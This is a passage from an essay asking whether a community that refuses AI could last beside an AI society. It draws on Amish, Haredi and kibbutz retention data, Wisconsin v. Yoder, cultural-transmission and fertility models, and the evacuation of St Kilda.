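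The Amish meet this condition, and so would an enclave beside an AI society that welcomed leavers. Children born in the sealed galaxy that the LessWrong post proposed would not be free in Kukathas's sense, because they would have nowhere else to go.

The record of Rumspringa supports him up to a point. Most young Amish people join the church after years of contact with outsiders, and in Geauga defection fell while more men took jobs outside the community. If people stayed mainly because they did not know what they were missing, more contact should have led more of them to leave.

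But young people can know about another way of life without being able to live it. A young woman with eight grades of school is trained for adult life at home but would be an unqualified worker outside. Her friends are usually Amish too, and in the strictest groups she has learned to fear hell if she does not join. Her choice may be sincere, and she may be glad of it all her life, but she might not have made it from a more equal starting point.

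The judges in *Hofer v. Hofer* disagreed over a similar issue. Justice Pigeon, dissenting, argued that religious freedom includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church cannot make rules that take this freedom from its members. Chief Justice Cartwright thought that people could agree to give up a claim to property if they later left, and that this did not limit their religious freedom. His argument is persuasive for an adult convert but weaker for someone born in a colony, who makes the agreement at about 20, has never owned anything and has no other home.

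### The children in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

Most Amish children leave school at 14, years before the church asks them to join. Justice William Douglas thought children should also be asked whether they wanted to stay in school.

Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade. Wisconsin required attendance until 16, and a county court fined each father five dollars. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the parents. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, concluded that enforcing the law would gravely endanger, if not destroy, the free exercise of the Amish religion. John Hostetler, a scholar of the Amish, had testified that compulsory high school would ultimately destroy the Amish community in the United States.

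Douglas accepted that the Amish objection to high school was sincere, but he did not think the parents alone should decide. Only one child, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and she had said that her own religious beliefs kept her out of school. Douglas therefore sided with the majority on her father. He dissented on the other two fathers and called for new hearings, because no court had heard their children. He cited research suggesting that the moral judgement of 14-year-olds approaches that of adults. He added that asking all the Amish children in Wisconsin would not be hard, since a 1968 survey had found only 256 of school age. He wrote that a child who wanted to become a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer would have to break with the Amish, and that a child whose schooling ended early might have their whole life "stunted and deformed."

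Burger replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and had never claimed that any child wanted to attend school against the parents' wishes. The ruling left open what a court should do if a child did. He also argued that if the state could require two more years of school to save children from their Amish parents, it would largely determine their religious future.

That last argument is the strongest reply to Douglas. If Hostetler was right about high school, sending Amish teenagers there would change what they wanted as well as reveal it. But keeping them at home shapes what they want too. Hearings would not have solved the problem either. Few 15-year-olds would contradict their father in a case against him, and those who agreed with him would have had only an Amish upbringing to judge by.

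The justices also disagreed about how many Amish children left. The majority found no specific evidence of losses and called the state's concern for leavers highly speculative. But Douglas cited Hostetler's observation that one Pennsylvania church had lost 30 percent, along with reports of rates up to 50 percent elsewhere. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority but found the question close, also noted that many children left. He wrote that some might want to be nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and that the state had a legitimate interest in preparing them for the lives they might choose. But he could not conclude that stopping at the eighth grade left children unable to pick up academic skills later. The Geauga directory later showed that more than a tenth of the people born from 1938 to 1957 had left. The majority was therefore wrong to treat the leavers as hypothetical, though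 the highest rates Douglas cited were not typical.

An enclave of objectors to AI could probably not rely on this ruling. The majority protected the Amish because their objection was religious and they had a three-century history. It wrote that Thoreau's withdrawal to Walden Pond would not have qualified, because his choice was philosophical and personal. Douglas disagreed here too, citing cases in which the court had exempted conscientious objectors from military service on moral grounds. If an AI society kept the majority's rule, a new, secular enclave would have to send its children to whatever schooling the law required.

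### An open future, and exits that women cannot use

The philosopher Joel Feinberg generalized Douglas's concern in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argued that children have some rights they cannot use until they grow up, such as the right to choose their own occupation or religion. Parents can violate these rights in advance by closing off the options, even if the child never complains. Feinberg thought education should leave children with as many options as possible, and he objected to schooling that fits them for only one way of life.

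One reply is that every upbringing closes some options. People raised outside hardly ever become Amish, so an ordinary education seems to close that option almost completely, though perhaps few outsiders want it. The reply is fair, but an Amish upbringing closes more options. A high-school graduate can still enter most occupations, while someone who leaves the Amish has farming, a trade or unskilled work until they make up the missing years of school.

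Feinberg's argument is a stronger objection to ending school early than to living apart. An enclave could refuse AI and still teach its children enough mathematics, science and history to qualify for work or study outside.

Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a right to leave does little for many of the people who need it most. Girls in patriarchal communities often get less education than boys, marry earlier, and learn to see themselves as subordinate. A woman who leaves to escape unfair treatment within her family and culture must also give them up. Kukathas replies to such critics that a state with the power to reform these communities may itself be oppressive, and much harder to escape.

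The counts of leavers give Okin's argument mixed support. Men left more often than women in Elkhart-LaGrange, but hardly more often in Geauga or among the Haredim. Similar rates do not prove that women are as free to leave as men. Women may have more reason to leave but also face harsher treatment if they do, as Regev and Gordon suggest of the Haredim, and the two effects could cancel out. Haredi girls get more secular education than boys, which is an exception to Okin's pattern. If Haredi women are less free to leave, the obstacle is probably something other than schooling, perhaps early marriage and motherhood.

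### What would happen if leaving were easier

A surrounding society could make staying more voluntary by guaranteeing outside schooling to every child in an enclave and by helping leavers with money, housing and companionship. Both measures would make leaving easier, so either might lower retention. A large fall would suggest that many members had stayed only because leaving was too hard. If few more left, the enclave would have better grounds for claiming that its members wanted to be there. Help for leavers would test this more clearly than schooling, which might change what young people want.

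Hostetler's forecast implies an enormous effect of schooling, but the ruling his testimony helped to win prevented a direct test. The Geauga directory allows a rough check. People born from 1958 to 1967 turned 14 between 1972 and 1981, so nearly all reached high-school age after the ruling. Five percent had left by 1993, compared with 11 percent of those born in the previous decade. If the ruling caused the whole difference, the extra year or two of school had raised defection by about six percentage points.

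That estimate is probably too high. Defection in Geauga had been falling for decades before the ruling, and the younger group had had less time to leave. Some states had also made arrangements with the Amish before 1972. But four years of high school and a diploma might have a larger effect than one or two years.

The Haredi evidence also suggests that secular schooling has a modest effect on leaving, since Haredi women get more of it than men but leave no more often. However, they usually study in Haredi schools, among other Haredi girls. The Amish parents, too, objected to the company and values of high school at least as much as to its lessons. Before the trial, their lawyer proposed a plan that Pennsylvania had adopted, in which Amish teenagers studied English, mathematics, health and social studies with an Amish teacher for three hours a week and otherwise worked at home. Wisconsin's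 school superintendent rejected it as not equivalent to ordinary schooling. An enclave that taught an outside curriculum in its own schools would probably lose fewer of its young than one that sent them to school among outsiders, though its children would also learn less about life outside.

Compulsion can also isolate a community further. In Carvalho's model of bans on Muslim women's veils, women who could not wear the veil in public might keep to their homes and neighbourhoods, and the community could become more religious as a result. An enclave that feared outside schools might likewise withdraw further or move away. Burger expected that if the state enforced its school attendance law, the Amish would either abandon their beliefs or move to a more tolerant region.

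Support for leavers might change fewer decisions than its advocates hope. Grants, housing and courses would help with the easiest problems, but the former Haredim in David and Keller's study struggled with belonging and meaning, and even leaving with a companion helped only a little. Support could still greatly improve the lives of people who had already decided to go. Surveys of leavers cannot show how many more people would leave if they had support, because the people whose decisions it might change are still inside.

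Iannaccone's theory suggests that losses might slow by themselves. If support led mainly the half-committed to leave, those who remained would be more committed on average, and their community would be worth more to them, as it was to the six in the example. But the example assumes that six people can run a community as well as ten. A small enclave might lose so many possible spouses, teachers and neighbours that life became harder for everyone who stayed.

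If guaranteed schooling and support doubled defection from 15 to 30 percent, a community with six children per woman would still double in size each generation. With three children per woman, it would grow by only 5 percent, and if defection tripled to 45 percent, it would shrink by about a sixth. An enclave with small families would therefore have the strongest motive to keep leaving hard. If it did, its retention rate would be poor evidence that its young had chosen to stay.

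## Retention and birth rates over many generations

Earlier projections of an enclave's size used a constant retention rate and family size for five generations. No real community has kept both steady for that long. Hutterite families have shrunk, and defection among the Geauga Amish fell steeply within three decades. Whether an enclave lasts for centuries therefore depends on what changes its retention rate and family size.

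### Why parents in a minority try harder

Economists have a standard model of how parents pass a way of life to their children. Bisin and Verdier (2023) explain the model, which they first published two decades earlier, and review later work in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*.

In the model, every adult has one child and belongs to one of two groups, which can stand for the enclave and the surrounding society. Parents spend effort on raising the child in their own way of life. If they succeed, the child keeps it. If they fail, the child copies an adult picked at random from the whole population. Let s be the enclave's share of the population, e the probability that enclave parents succeed, and f the probability that outside parents do. Then

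probability that an enclave child stays = e + (1 − e) × s

probability that an outside child joins = (1 − f) × s

Parents choose how hard to try. They judge the child's future by their own values, so they want the child to live as they do. Let d be the strength of that wish among enclave parents. If they raise e by one percentage point, the child's chance of staying rises by only 1 − s points, because some of the children they fail to persuade would have copied an enclave member anyway. If effort costs them e² / 2, their best choice is

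e = (1 − s) × d

Outside parents, whose wish has strength g, do best by choosing f = s × g. Parents in a small group try harder because a child they fail to persuade will almost certainly copy an outsider.

Suppose a society of one million adults includes an enclave of 10,000, so that s is 0.01. Enclave parents care a great deal about keeping their children (d = 0.8), while outside parents don't much mind if theirs join the enclave (g = 0.2). Enclave parents then succeed with probability 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. About 7,940 of their 10,000 children stay, including about 20 whose parents failed but who copied a member anyway. Outside parents hardly try (f = 0.002), and about 1 percent of their 990,000 children, or 9,880, copy an enclave member and join. The enclave grows to about 17,820 in one generation. As it grows, its parents try less and outside parents try harder, until the enclave settles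 at d / (d + g), or 80 percent of the population.

This does not happen to the Amish, because hardly anyone joins them. They make up for departures with births. Without the joiners, the 10,000 in the example would fall to 7,940 and keep shrinking by about a fifth each generation. If each woman had six children instead of two, about 23,800 would stay.

The assumption of random copying also fits badly, because young Amish people spend Rumspringa mostly with one another and so have mostly Amish people to copy. Bisin and Verdier describe a version of the model in which children copy people in their own social network. As a simplification, h can stand for the share of enclave members among the people a child might copy, and replace s for the enclave's children. With d still at 0.8, retention is 79 percent if h is 1 percent, 70 percent if h is one half, and 91 percent if h is nine-tenths. Retention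 dips in the middle because parents make less effort as h rises, and at first the better company doesn't make up for it. The dip loosely matches the low retention of the New Order Amish, whose lives overlap more with those of their neighbours. But New Order parents may also mind less if a child joins the Mennonites, which would lower d and also reduce retention.

Minorities survive in the model only because their parents try harder when their group is small. Bisin and Verdier also discuss versions in which parents try harder as their group grows, perhaps because the task looks less hopeless. In those versions, the population tends towards uniformity, and a small enclave could become discouraged and disappear. The Amish kept more of their children while they were a tiny minority, which favours the first version, but their numbers were growing at the same time.

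### Do fertile groups keep growing?

In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) extended the model to let the number of children vary between groups, and fitted it to American and world data. In their simulations, groups with many children and high retention persist, gain share and eventually make the total population grow. Muslims are the largest religious tradition after ten generations. Galiani and Sosa conclude that human extinction is unlikely even if births remain below replacement, about 2.1 children per woman, in every country. This requires at least one group that stays above replacement and passes on its identity effectively.

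The result also depends on how Galiani and Sosa divide the population. When they divided Americans by race, the simulated population shrank, but when they divided them by religion, it grew. In the blog post *you can make future population decline* (2026), an economist traced the contradiction to the data. For race, Galiani and Sosa used the total fertility rate for 2023, which reflects births in a single year, and nearly every group was below replacement. For religion, they used the number of children women had had by the end of their childbearing years, which reflects births over the previous two decades or more. On that measure Mormons had 3.4 children and Muslims 2.4. Galiani and Sosa also assumed wider gaps in births and retention between religions than between races. The economist accepted that fertile groups would become a larger share of the population but did not believe that they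 would make the total grow.

The choice of measure matters for the Mormon figure of 3.4 children per woman. By the church's count, the number of new children in its membership fell from about 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic. A model that uses 3.4 for ten generations therefore starts from a family size that younger Mormons may already have abandoned.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, had already argued that passing on large families is not enough to prevent decline. They divided people into a high-fertility type and a low-fertility type. Let F be the number of daughters a high-fertility woman has, and p the share of those daughters who also become high-fertility women. If nobody moves the other way, the fertile group shrinks whenever

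p × F < 1

This is the break-even rule in another form, with F equal to half of n and p in the role of r.

They also gave an example in which people move both ways between a high-fertility group and a low-fertility group. Women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each, and women in the low-fertility group have 0.33. Eighty percent of the high-fertility group's daughters stay in it, and a quarter of the low-fertility group's daughters switch to it. The high-fertility group is above replacement, keeps most of its daughters and attracts converts, yet the population still declines. In the long run it shrinks by a little over 1 percent per generation, and without the converts it would shrink by 4 percent. A researcher who surveyed this population would find that mothers with many daughters tend to have daughters who do the same, and might wrongly conclude that the high-fertility group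 would take over.

Arenberg and colleagues then checked whether groups with high birth rates keep them. They used surveys from 48 mostly poorer countries, home to nearly 45 percent of the world's people. In all but two of the countries, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by age 30, on average, than women born in the early 1950s. They also split Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town or the countryside, and births fell in all 16.

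In both papers, a group grows only if enough of its children stay. The papers differ on whether any group will keep meeting that condition for many generations. Galiani and Sosa's result depends on a group staying fertile, while Arenberg and colleagues expect birth rates in even the most fertile groups to fall towards or below replacement.

Evidence from the enclaves supports the direction of change that Arenberg and colleagues describe, but does not yet show where it will end. Haredi births in Israel fell by about one per woman, to 6.5, in under two decades. If that decline continued in a straight line and 13 percent kept leaving, the Haredi birth rate would fall to the break-even level of about 2.3 children per woman near the end of this century. Birth rates rarely move in straight lines, so the date is only a rough guide to how much time such a community has. Amish births could fall by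 three-fifths before the Amish stopped growing.

Separation does not fully protect a community's birth rate from outside trends. In an excerpt published by Marginal Revolution, Lyman Stone compared Amish births with the American rate and found that the two tend to rise and fall together. Amish births fell faster than the national rate from the early 1980s to 2000, rose sharply in the late 2000s, and have declined since. The Amish are too few to affect the national rate, so either outside trends influence them or something they share with other Americans, such as the economy, affects both. Judging from this one short comparison, an enclave that depended on trade with an AI society might see its birth rate follow that society's, even if it kept out its ideas.

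### Selection among those who stay

Retention might rise over time without any change in what a community offers. If the people least suited to its life leave, and suitability runs in families, each generation will descend from people who were more willing than average to stay.

For example, suppose half the children in a community are well suited to its life and 5 percent of them leave, while 25 percent of the other half leave. The community loses 15 percent overall. If every child takes after its parents and both kinds have equally large families, the next generation loses about 14 percent and the sixth just under 10, even if the rules, the schools and the world outside stay the same.

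The anthropologist Henry Harpending and his co-author Gregory Cochran proposed that this has happened to the Amish, who accept very few newcomers and lose some of their young each generation. They called the process "boiling off". Weight and Harpending (2016), in *Some Uses of Models of Quantitative Genetic Selection in Social Science*, gave the supposed trait a name, AQ or "Amish Quotient", by analogy with IQ. It stands for a person's affinity for the plain life, and people with low AQ leave. They used the breeder's equation, with which farmers and biologists predict the result of selective breeding:

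response = heritability × selection

Selection on a trait is the difference between its average among people who become parents in the community and its average among everyone born there. Heritability is the share of the differences in the trait between people that comes from their genes. The response is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

The Geauga figures allow a rough test of whether selection, as in Weight and Harpending's theory, was the main cause of falling defection. Of the people born there around 1930, 31 percent left. If AQ follows a bell curve and those who left had the lowest scores, the average of those who stayed would be about half a standard deviation above the average of everyone born in the community. With a heritability of one half, the next generation's average would rise by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If nothing else changed,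 about 23 percent of that generation would leave. Only 5 percent of those born thirty years later had left by the time of the directory, so selection can account for at most a modest part of the fall.

Selection also cannot explain why defection sometimes rises, as it has among the Haredim and once did among the Lancaster Amish. In those cases, other causes outweighed any selection.

Direct evidence for the trait is thin. Weight and Harpending used personality questionnaires that another researcher had given to 25 young Amish men and 25 other young men from the same Indiana county. The two groups' answers differed, but upbringing alone could explain the difference. A proper test would compare young siblings, some of whom later left and some of whom stayed, preferably over two generations. The sibling effect in Geauga is consistent with inherited temperament, but it has other possible explanations.

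Selection can work through upbringing as well as genes. Some parents may be better at raising children who stay, and those children may learn to raise their own in the same way. If the few Geauga families that lost most of their children had few Amish descendants, whatever led those children to leave would become rarer. This would have lowered defection there by at most about a third.

*Religion, fertility and genes* (Rowthorn, 2011) models how people leaving a religious group with high birth rates affect the society outside it. In the model, culture alone determines how many children people have, but people who carry a certain gene are more likely to become or remain religious. According to *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, Rowthorn gave each of the four combinations of gene and belief its own probability of switching between belief and unbelief,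 and assumed that believers marry only believers. Leavers who have the gene therefore take it into the secular population, where their descendants may become religious again and have larger families.

According to Collins's summary of the results in *Heritability of religion and fertility*, if religious people have two or three times as many children as others, the make-up of the population changes greatly within five to ten generations. With 1.3 times as many, a gene that predisposes people to religion might need several hundred generations to dominate. Defection reduces the number of religious people and slows the gene's spread, but does not stop it. Even when half of each generation leaves the religious group, the gene reaches most of the population within 20 generations, or about 600 years.

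Rowthorn assumed the gene in his model and did not claim to have found it. Collins and a co-author later built a model that applies similar reasoning to family size itself. Arenberg and colleagues object that this model predicts ever-rising birth rates in countries where births have already fallen, the opposite of what developed countries have experienced for half a century. The model does not account for changes in how many children people want.

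If Harpending and Cochran's boiling-off hypothesis is right, an enclave gradually fills with people who like its way of life. In Rowthorn's model, some of the people most inclined towards that life end up outside, where an enclave open to converts could recruit them. Neither process would help much in the first few generations. Selection also works only through temptations that a community has already faced. Amish families have had generations to lose the members who most wanted cars and careers, but not those who would leave for something they have not yet been offered.

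### When communities split

A community can also become stricter on average because its strict part grows faster than its mild part. The Associated Press figures for the Amish give a rough idea of how fast this could happen. Suppose a church of 100,000 people splits, and 10,000 of them form a strict group that has nine children per family and loses 5 percent of them. The rest have five children per family and lose half. At these rates, the strict group multiplies by about 4.3 each generation and the mild group by 1.25.

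| Generations after the split | Strict group | Mild group | Strict share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 42,750 | 112,500 | 28% |
| 2 | 182,800 | 140,600 | 57% |
| 3 | 781,300 | 175,800 | 82% |

Retention across both groups rises from 57.5 percent among the first generation's children to 90 percent among the children born three generations later, even though no family has changed its behaviour. Part of the long rise in Amish retention could have happened this way, though nobody seems to have measured how much. The example exaggerates the speed, because nine children per family is too many to sustain for long and the Amish as a whole have about six.

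Bisin and Verdier review a model by Wu and Zhang in which a moderate group between two extreme ones can also die out. Parents in each extreme group dislike the opposite extreme more than they dislike the moderates. If they dislike it at least twice as much, they try so much harder than moderate parents to pass on their culture that the moderates eventually disappear. Otherwise, all three groups survive.

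A strict enclave, a mild one that admitted AI doctors, and the AI society would loosely resemble these three groups. The mild enclave would then have a better chance of lasting if parents in the strict enclave thought joining it was nearly as bad as joining the AI society. The Swartzentrubers, who shun members for joining the Old Order, seem to see their milder neighbours this way. But Wu and Zhang's model leaves out differences in family size, which mattered most in the Amish example.

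Each generation could also become stricter than the last, because parents who expect the outside world to pull their children towards the middle may raise them more strictly than they live themselves. In a model by Michaeli and Wu, which Bisin and Verdier also review, this can drive groups further apart with each generation. In a related model by Spiro, which makes different assumptions, parents do the same but the groups still converge, only more slowly. Neither model is based on data from separatist communities.

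Strict groups may relax their rules, as some Quakers did, or lose members to milder groups. They can keep replacing lax groups only if new strict groups keep breaking away and each is large enough to survive. This is easier for a population of 400,000 than for an enclave of a few hundred families.

### Forecasts that separatists will inherit the world

Some writers have extended these trends to the whole world. Eric Kaufmann's *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010) argued that religious people have more children than secular people, that fundamentalists have more than moderates, and that enough of the fundamentalists' children stay in the faith that their share of the population grows. He discussed evangelical Protestants and Mormons as well as the Amish, the Hutterites and the Haredim.

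Kaufmann's forecast has done poorly for the larger and more open groups. Arenberg and colleagues, who dispute his book's account, among others, report that American women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children than those born in the 1940s, among both the religious and the non-religious. The share of Americans who described themselves as religious fell from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. Kaufmann also cited a projection of 63 million Mormons by 2080, which assumed growth of 30 percent a decade, but the church grew by about 18 percent in the 2010s, from 14.1 to 16.7 million. The Amish and the Haredim have continued to grow quickly, so high retention and large families have lasted mainly in groups that keep more distance from the surrounding society.

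In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that world population will fall because low birth rates have deep roots in the dominant global culture. He expects the shrinking economy to halt innovation for several centuries, starting in about 40 years. He also expects insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews to grow and replace the lost population, much as he thinks fertile Christians came to dominate a declining Roman Empire. These groups will probably discard many of the values and innovations that people now cherish. Hanson doubts that elites will prevent this, since he expects them to reject the cultural changes that larger families would require.

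The halt in innovation matters to his argument because a community gives up little by declining new technology if hardly any appears. The forecast also depends on conditions staying stable for a long time. At their recent rate of growth, the Amish would need about 14 doublings, or a little over 300 years, to match today's world population of roughly eight billion.

Hanson allows that people may develop human-level AI or much longer lives before innovation stops, though he calls these "off chances". An AI society would already have the first, and might well bring the second. If AI systems did the research and most of the work, a falling human population would no longer slow innovation, and each generation in the enclave would have to refuse more technology than its parents did. Hanson's reason for expecting insular groups to prosper would then no longer hold, though they might still prosper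 for other reasons.

Kaufmann expected strict religious groups to grow as a share of societies that went on modernising, as the Amish did through a century of rapid change. Because his argument does not require modernisation to halt, it applies better to an AI society than Hanson's does, but only for groups as separate as the Amish, and only if their young keep staying as the technological gap widens. Even then, an enclave might outnumber its neighbours without gaining much influence, because population size would matter less in an AI society.

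## When the outside society is much richer

Between 1930 and 2000, American income per head more than quadrupled after inflation. Over much of the same period, defection fell steeply in Geauga and some other Amish settlements, so greater wealth outside does not always lead more of the young to leave. This is weak evidence about an enclave beside an AI society, however, because the Amish grew richer too, and an Amish leaver could seldom expect to earn the average American income.

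### How the Amish kept pace

Amish farmers have long produced for outside buyers. In Pennsylvania they planted more wheat when the Civil War raised its price and switched to tobacco when wheat prices fell. By 1940 they also sold milk and poultry. Church rules made selling to outsiders harder. In 1977 Indiana required dairy farmers to cool fresh milk to 50 degrees Fahrenheit within two hours, which took equipment that many congregations banned. Some Amish groups still forbid cooling tanks, and others allow them if they run on batteries instead of grid electricity.

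From the 1970s, the number of Amish businesses in Lancaster County grew much faster than the Amish population. Ericksen and colleagues found that about half of the county's Amish men were not farming in the late 1970s, though some of them had retired. Among the young husbands they interviewed who had married in 1972, 15 were not farmers. Six of these worked for other Amish people, six ran their own businesses and only three worked for outsiders. Since then, Amish firms have expanded in construction, furniture and tourism, and online shops sell Amish furniture abroad. As other Americans grew richer, they spent more on what the Amish made, so the Amish shared in some of the country's growth.

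Nobody seems to have measured how much richer the outside society is. Ericksen and colleagues asked about income, but many families refused to answer and many fathers had already handed over their farms, so the researchers could say only that living standards varied widely.

Land prices show more clearly how outside wealth affected the Amish. Ericksen and colleagues cite a 48-acre Lancaster farm that sold for $305,000 in 1978, about 17 times the median American family's income that year. Amish buyers borrowed against farms they already owned and did not expect to repay the loans in their lifetimes. One man told the researchers that a son might get his father's farm for half of what the father had paid. High land prices therefore gave a son with such a father more reason to stay, since he would probably give up a fortune by leaving, but gave other sons less.

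The income that matters most to a young person is what they could earn after leaving, and most Amish who leave have eight grades of schooling. Real wages for American men who had not finished high school fell from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, even as average income rose. The Geauga Amish born from 1958 to 1967, of whom only 5 percent left, made their choice in those years. But low wages for people with little schooling cannot explain why the defection rate had already halved between those born around 1930 and those born around 1940, because unskilled men's wages were rising quickly when the second group came of age. The directories do not show why more of that group stayed.

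Amish families also keep what they earn, so successful members have little to gain financially by leaving. Ericksen and colleagues thought that those who left Lancaster were probably the poorer members, and that their departure may have strengthened the community by keeping more of its income inside.

### Equal shares and the pull of wages

A kibbutz is an Israeli commune that usually has a few hundred members. Young socialist immigrants founded the first, Degania, in 1910. For most of the twentieth century, members owned no private property and shared their earnings equally, so the most able had the most to gain by leaving. Members also used modern machinery, ran factories, served in the army and mixed freely with other Israelis. We can therefore learn from kibbutzim how income affects leaving, but not how refusing technology does.

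The economist Ran Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, treats the kibbutz as insurance. Its young founders did not know who would prosper, so they agreed to share whatever they earned. Once people learned what they could earn, the most productive had a reason to leave, but they were discouraged by the prospect of forfeiting the common property. Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report* quotes him as saying that members could take their brains with them but not their houses.

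In his model, half the members can earn a high income H and half a low income L, inside or outside. The common property is worth K to each member. Under equal sharing each receives (H + L) / 2 + K, so a productive member gains by leaving whenever

K < (H − L) / 2

Suppose H is 100, L is 60 and K is 30. Each member receives 110, and the productive stay. If the productive can then earn 140 while the others still earn 60, equal sharing gives everyone 130, and the productive leave. Those who remain share all the common property among half as many people and receive 120 each. The kibbutz could instead keep everyone by ending equal sharing and paying the productive 140 and the others 120. Nobody would gain by leaving, and the less productive would be no worse off than if the productive had gone.

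In this model, an equal rise in everyone's earnings does not change members' incentive to leave, because they earn the extra money inside the community as well. Communes that sold in the same markets as their neighbours roughly fit this assumption. An enclave that refused AI would not share in the AI society's gains, so even an equal rise in outside earnings would give all its members more reason to leave. This extends the model beyond the case Abramitzky studied.

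### Who left, and what the debt crisis did

*Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (Abramitzky, 2004) tracks the same people across Israel's 1983 and 1995 censuses. Of 1,577 kibbutz members aged 21 to 54 in 1983, 343, or 22 percent, had left by 1995. Having at least a high school education raised the chance of leaving by 9.8 percentage points. People in highly skilled occupations were over 8 points more likely to leave, and people in low-skilled ones over 9 points less likely. Leavers earned more in the city than similar people who had grown up there. People who joined a kibbutz had earned less beforehand than those who did not join.

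Educated people leave the countryside in many countries, so some skilled members might have left the kibbutzim even without equal sharing. But skilled people were more over-represented among those leaving kibbutzim than among those leaving other rural places in Israel. Kibbutz members were less likely to leave overall, which fits the idea that common property kept them there.

The census study counted adult members, so its 22 percent figure doesn't measure how many children raised on a kibbutz left. The estimates for children are anecdotal. In Reason's *Is the Kibbutz Kaput?* (1990), one member says that two-thirds of the young were leaving, though two-thirds used to stay. Others told the reporter that half left. If only a third stayed, a kibbutz would need six children per woman to replace its members, far more than most secular Israeli families had.

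A financial crisis allowed Abramitzky to test whether wealth kept members in. In the early 1980s many kibbutzim borrowed heavily, partly to enlarge family homes so that children could live with their parents instead of in communal children's houses. Inflation was eroding the real value of the loans, but in 1985 the government's anti-inflation programme linked debts to prices and raised interest rates, and some kibbutzim suddenly owed far more than they could pay. Kibbutzim had guaranteed one another's debts, but a later settlement ended the guarantee. Communities with similar living standards now differed greatly in wealth. Abramitzky argues that this was largely because of the timing of their loans and the luck of their financial officers.

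He compared the wealth of 184 kibbutzim, about 70 percent of the total, using their credit ratings, fixed capital and the government's assessment of their finances. While all of them still shared equally, the richer ones lost fewer members. The exit rate was 0.57 percentage points lower for each step up a four-step credit rating, after he allowed for size, age and other differences. The share of votes for socialist parties, his measure of ideology here, made no difference to exit.

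Wealth also predicted which kibbutzim kept equal sharing when others gave it up. A kibbutz one standard deviation richer than average had about a 26 percent chance of keeping it, compared with 14 percent for an average one. Ideology helped too, and membership of Artzi, the more socialist of the two main kibbutz movements, raised the chance from 13.5 to 23 percent. Wealth alone accounted for 14 percent of the variation in equality, ideology alone for 6 percent, and the two together for 17 percent, so most of the variation had other causes.

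Wealth could be measured only after the crisis, so a kibbutz may have received a worse credit rating because it had lost its best workers. Better-run communities may also have avoided both debt and departures. Kobi Braude (2019), reviewing Abramitzky's later book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, cautions against generalising from 1983–1995 to the movement's whole history. He notes that kibbutzim also lost political support and relied on farming and traditional industries that were struggling throughout Israel. The kibbutz researcher Leviatan describes the crisis as ideological as well as economic. Still, this is the best evidence that outside wages draw members away, because it shows who left and compares communities that the same shock hit unequally.

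### The kibbutzim change their rules

The kibbutzim's response largely fits the model. JTA's *Israel at 50 Vastly Different Kibbutzim Struggle to Hold on to Youth* (1999) reports that about 30 percent of kibbutzim by then paid members according to their jobs. At Kfar Ruppin the difference between high and low earners was only $140, but its secretary thought an egalitarian kibbutz had become very difficult to sustain. By 2004 only about 15 percent of kibbutzim shared everything equally. Most had adopted a "safety net", under which members keep part of their earnings and pool the rest.

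The change has continued slowly. In *Communal and Interwoven Kibbutzim*, a Hebrew-language survey, Getz and Goldemberg (2025) count 34 communal kibbutzim at the end of 2024, 13 percent of the total, down from 41 five years earlier. Two of the 34 had decided to change, and eight more were discussing it. Even among these communal kibbutzim, 23 let members buy private cars. In four of them, new members join on the reformed terms while older members keep equal sharing. Getz and Goldemberg expect most members to be on the reformed terms eventually if nobody can move between the two arrangements.

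Socialist conviction seems to have delayed the move away from equal sharing without preventing it. In 2004, Artzi kibbutzim were still almost 20 percentage points more likely to share equally than those of the other main movement. Twenty years later, only 12 percent of kibbutzim in each movement did so. Among religious kibbutzim, 31 percent remained communal. Faith may have helped them, but Abramitzky notes that they also escaped the financial crisis.

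People returned to the kibbutzim after the reforms. The Forward's *Kibbutz Culture Changes — and Kids Come Back* reports that the kibbutz population, including residents who are not members, grew from about 115,700 in 2001 to 155,455, mostly after 2008. *From generation to generation*, a study of kibbutz family relations, finds that many of the founders' grandchildren left but that the youngest generation has been returning to communities that suit it better. The Jerusalem Institute reports a survey in which 78 percent of members rarely thought of leaving, compared with 53 percent in 2002, but surveys of members leave out everyone who has already left.

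The population therefore recovered, but only about one in eight kibbutzim kept equal sharing, the rule that most distinguished them from ordinary villages. An enclave could make a similar compromise only by relaxing its refusal of AI, since that refusal would cause the income gap. If this inference is right, outside wealth could end an enclave's way of life even if its people stayed.

### St Kilda

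St Kilda, a group of islands about 40 miles west of Scotland's Outer Hebrides, shows what can happen when a community has no such bargain to make. Its people lived mainly on seabirds, sheep and small plots of grain. Distance, rather than rules, kept them apart from the outside world. In the nineteenth century, tourist steamers brought visitors, cash and a view of mainland life. A naval detachment stationed there in the First World War brought regular mail and paid work.

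After the war the young left for jobs on the mainland. The population fell from 73 in 1920 to 37 in 1928. In May 1930 the islanders petitioned the government to move them, saying that several men had decided to leave that year and that the rest, including the widows those men supported, could not get through another winter without them. The government evacuated the last 36 people in August.

Isolation, illness and the declining market for the islanders' feathers and cloth all contributed to the evacuation, so St Kilda does not show the effect of income alone. But it does show how abruptly a small community can end. Only a few of the 36 islanders were young men planning to leave, but everyone else depended on their work. An enclave of similar size might face the same danger, even if most of its members wanted to stay.

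### Captives who chose the poorer society

In colonial America some people chose not to live in the richer society they had been born in. Benjamin Franklin described them in a 1753 letter to the English merchant Peter Collinson. He wrote that colonists captured young by Native Americans and later ransomed by their friends often tired of English life and escaped back to the woods. He told of one man who came home to a good estate, gave it to his younger brother, and kept only a gun and a coat. Franklin added that Native children raised among the English also went back to their own people after visiting their relatives.

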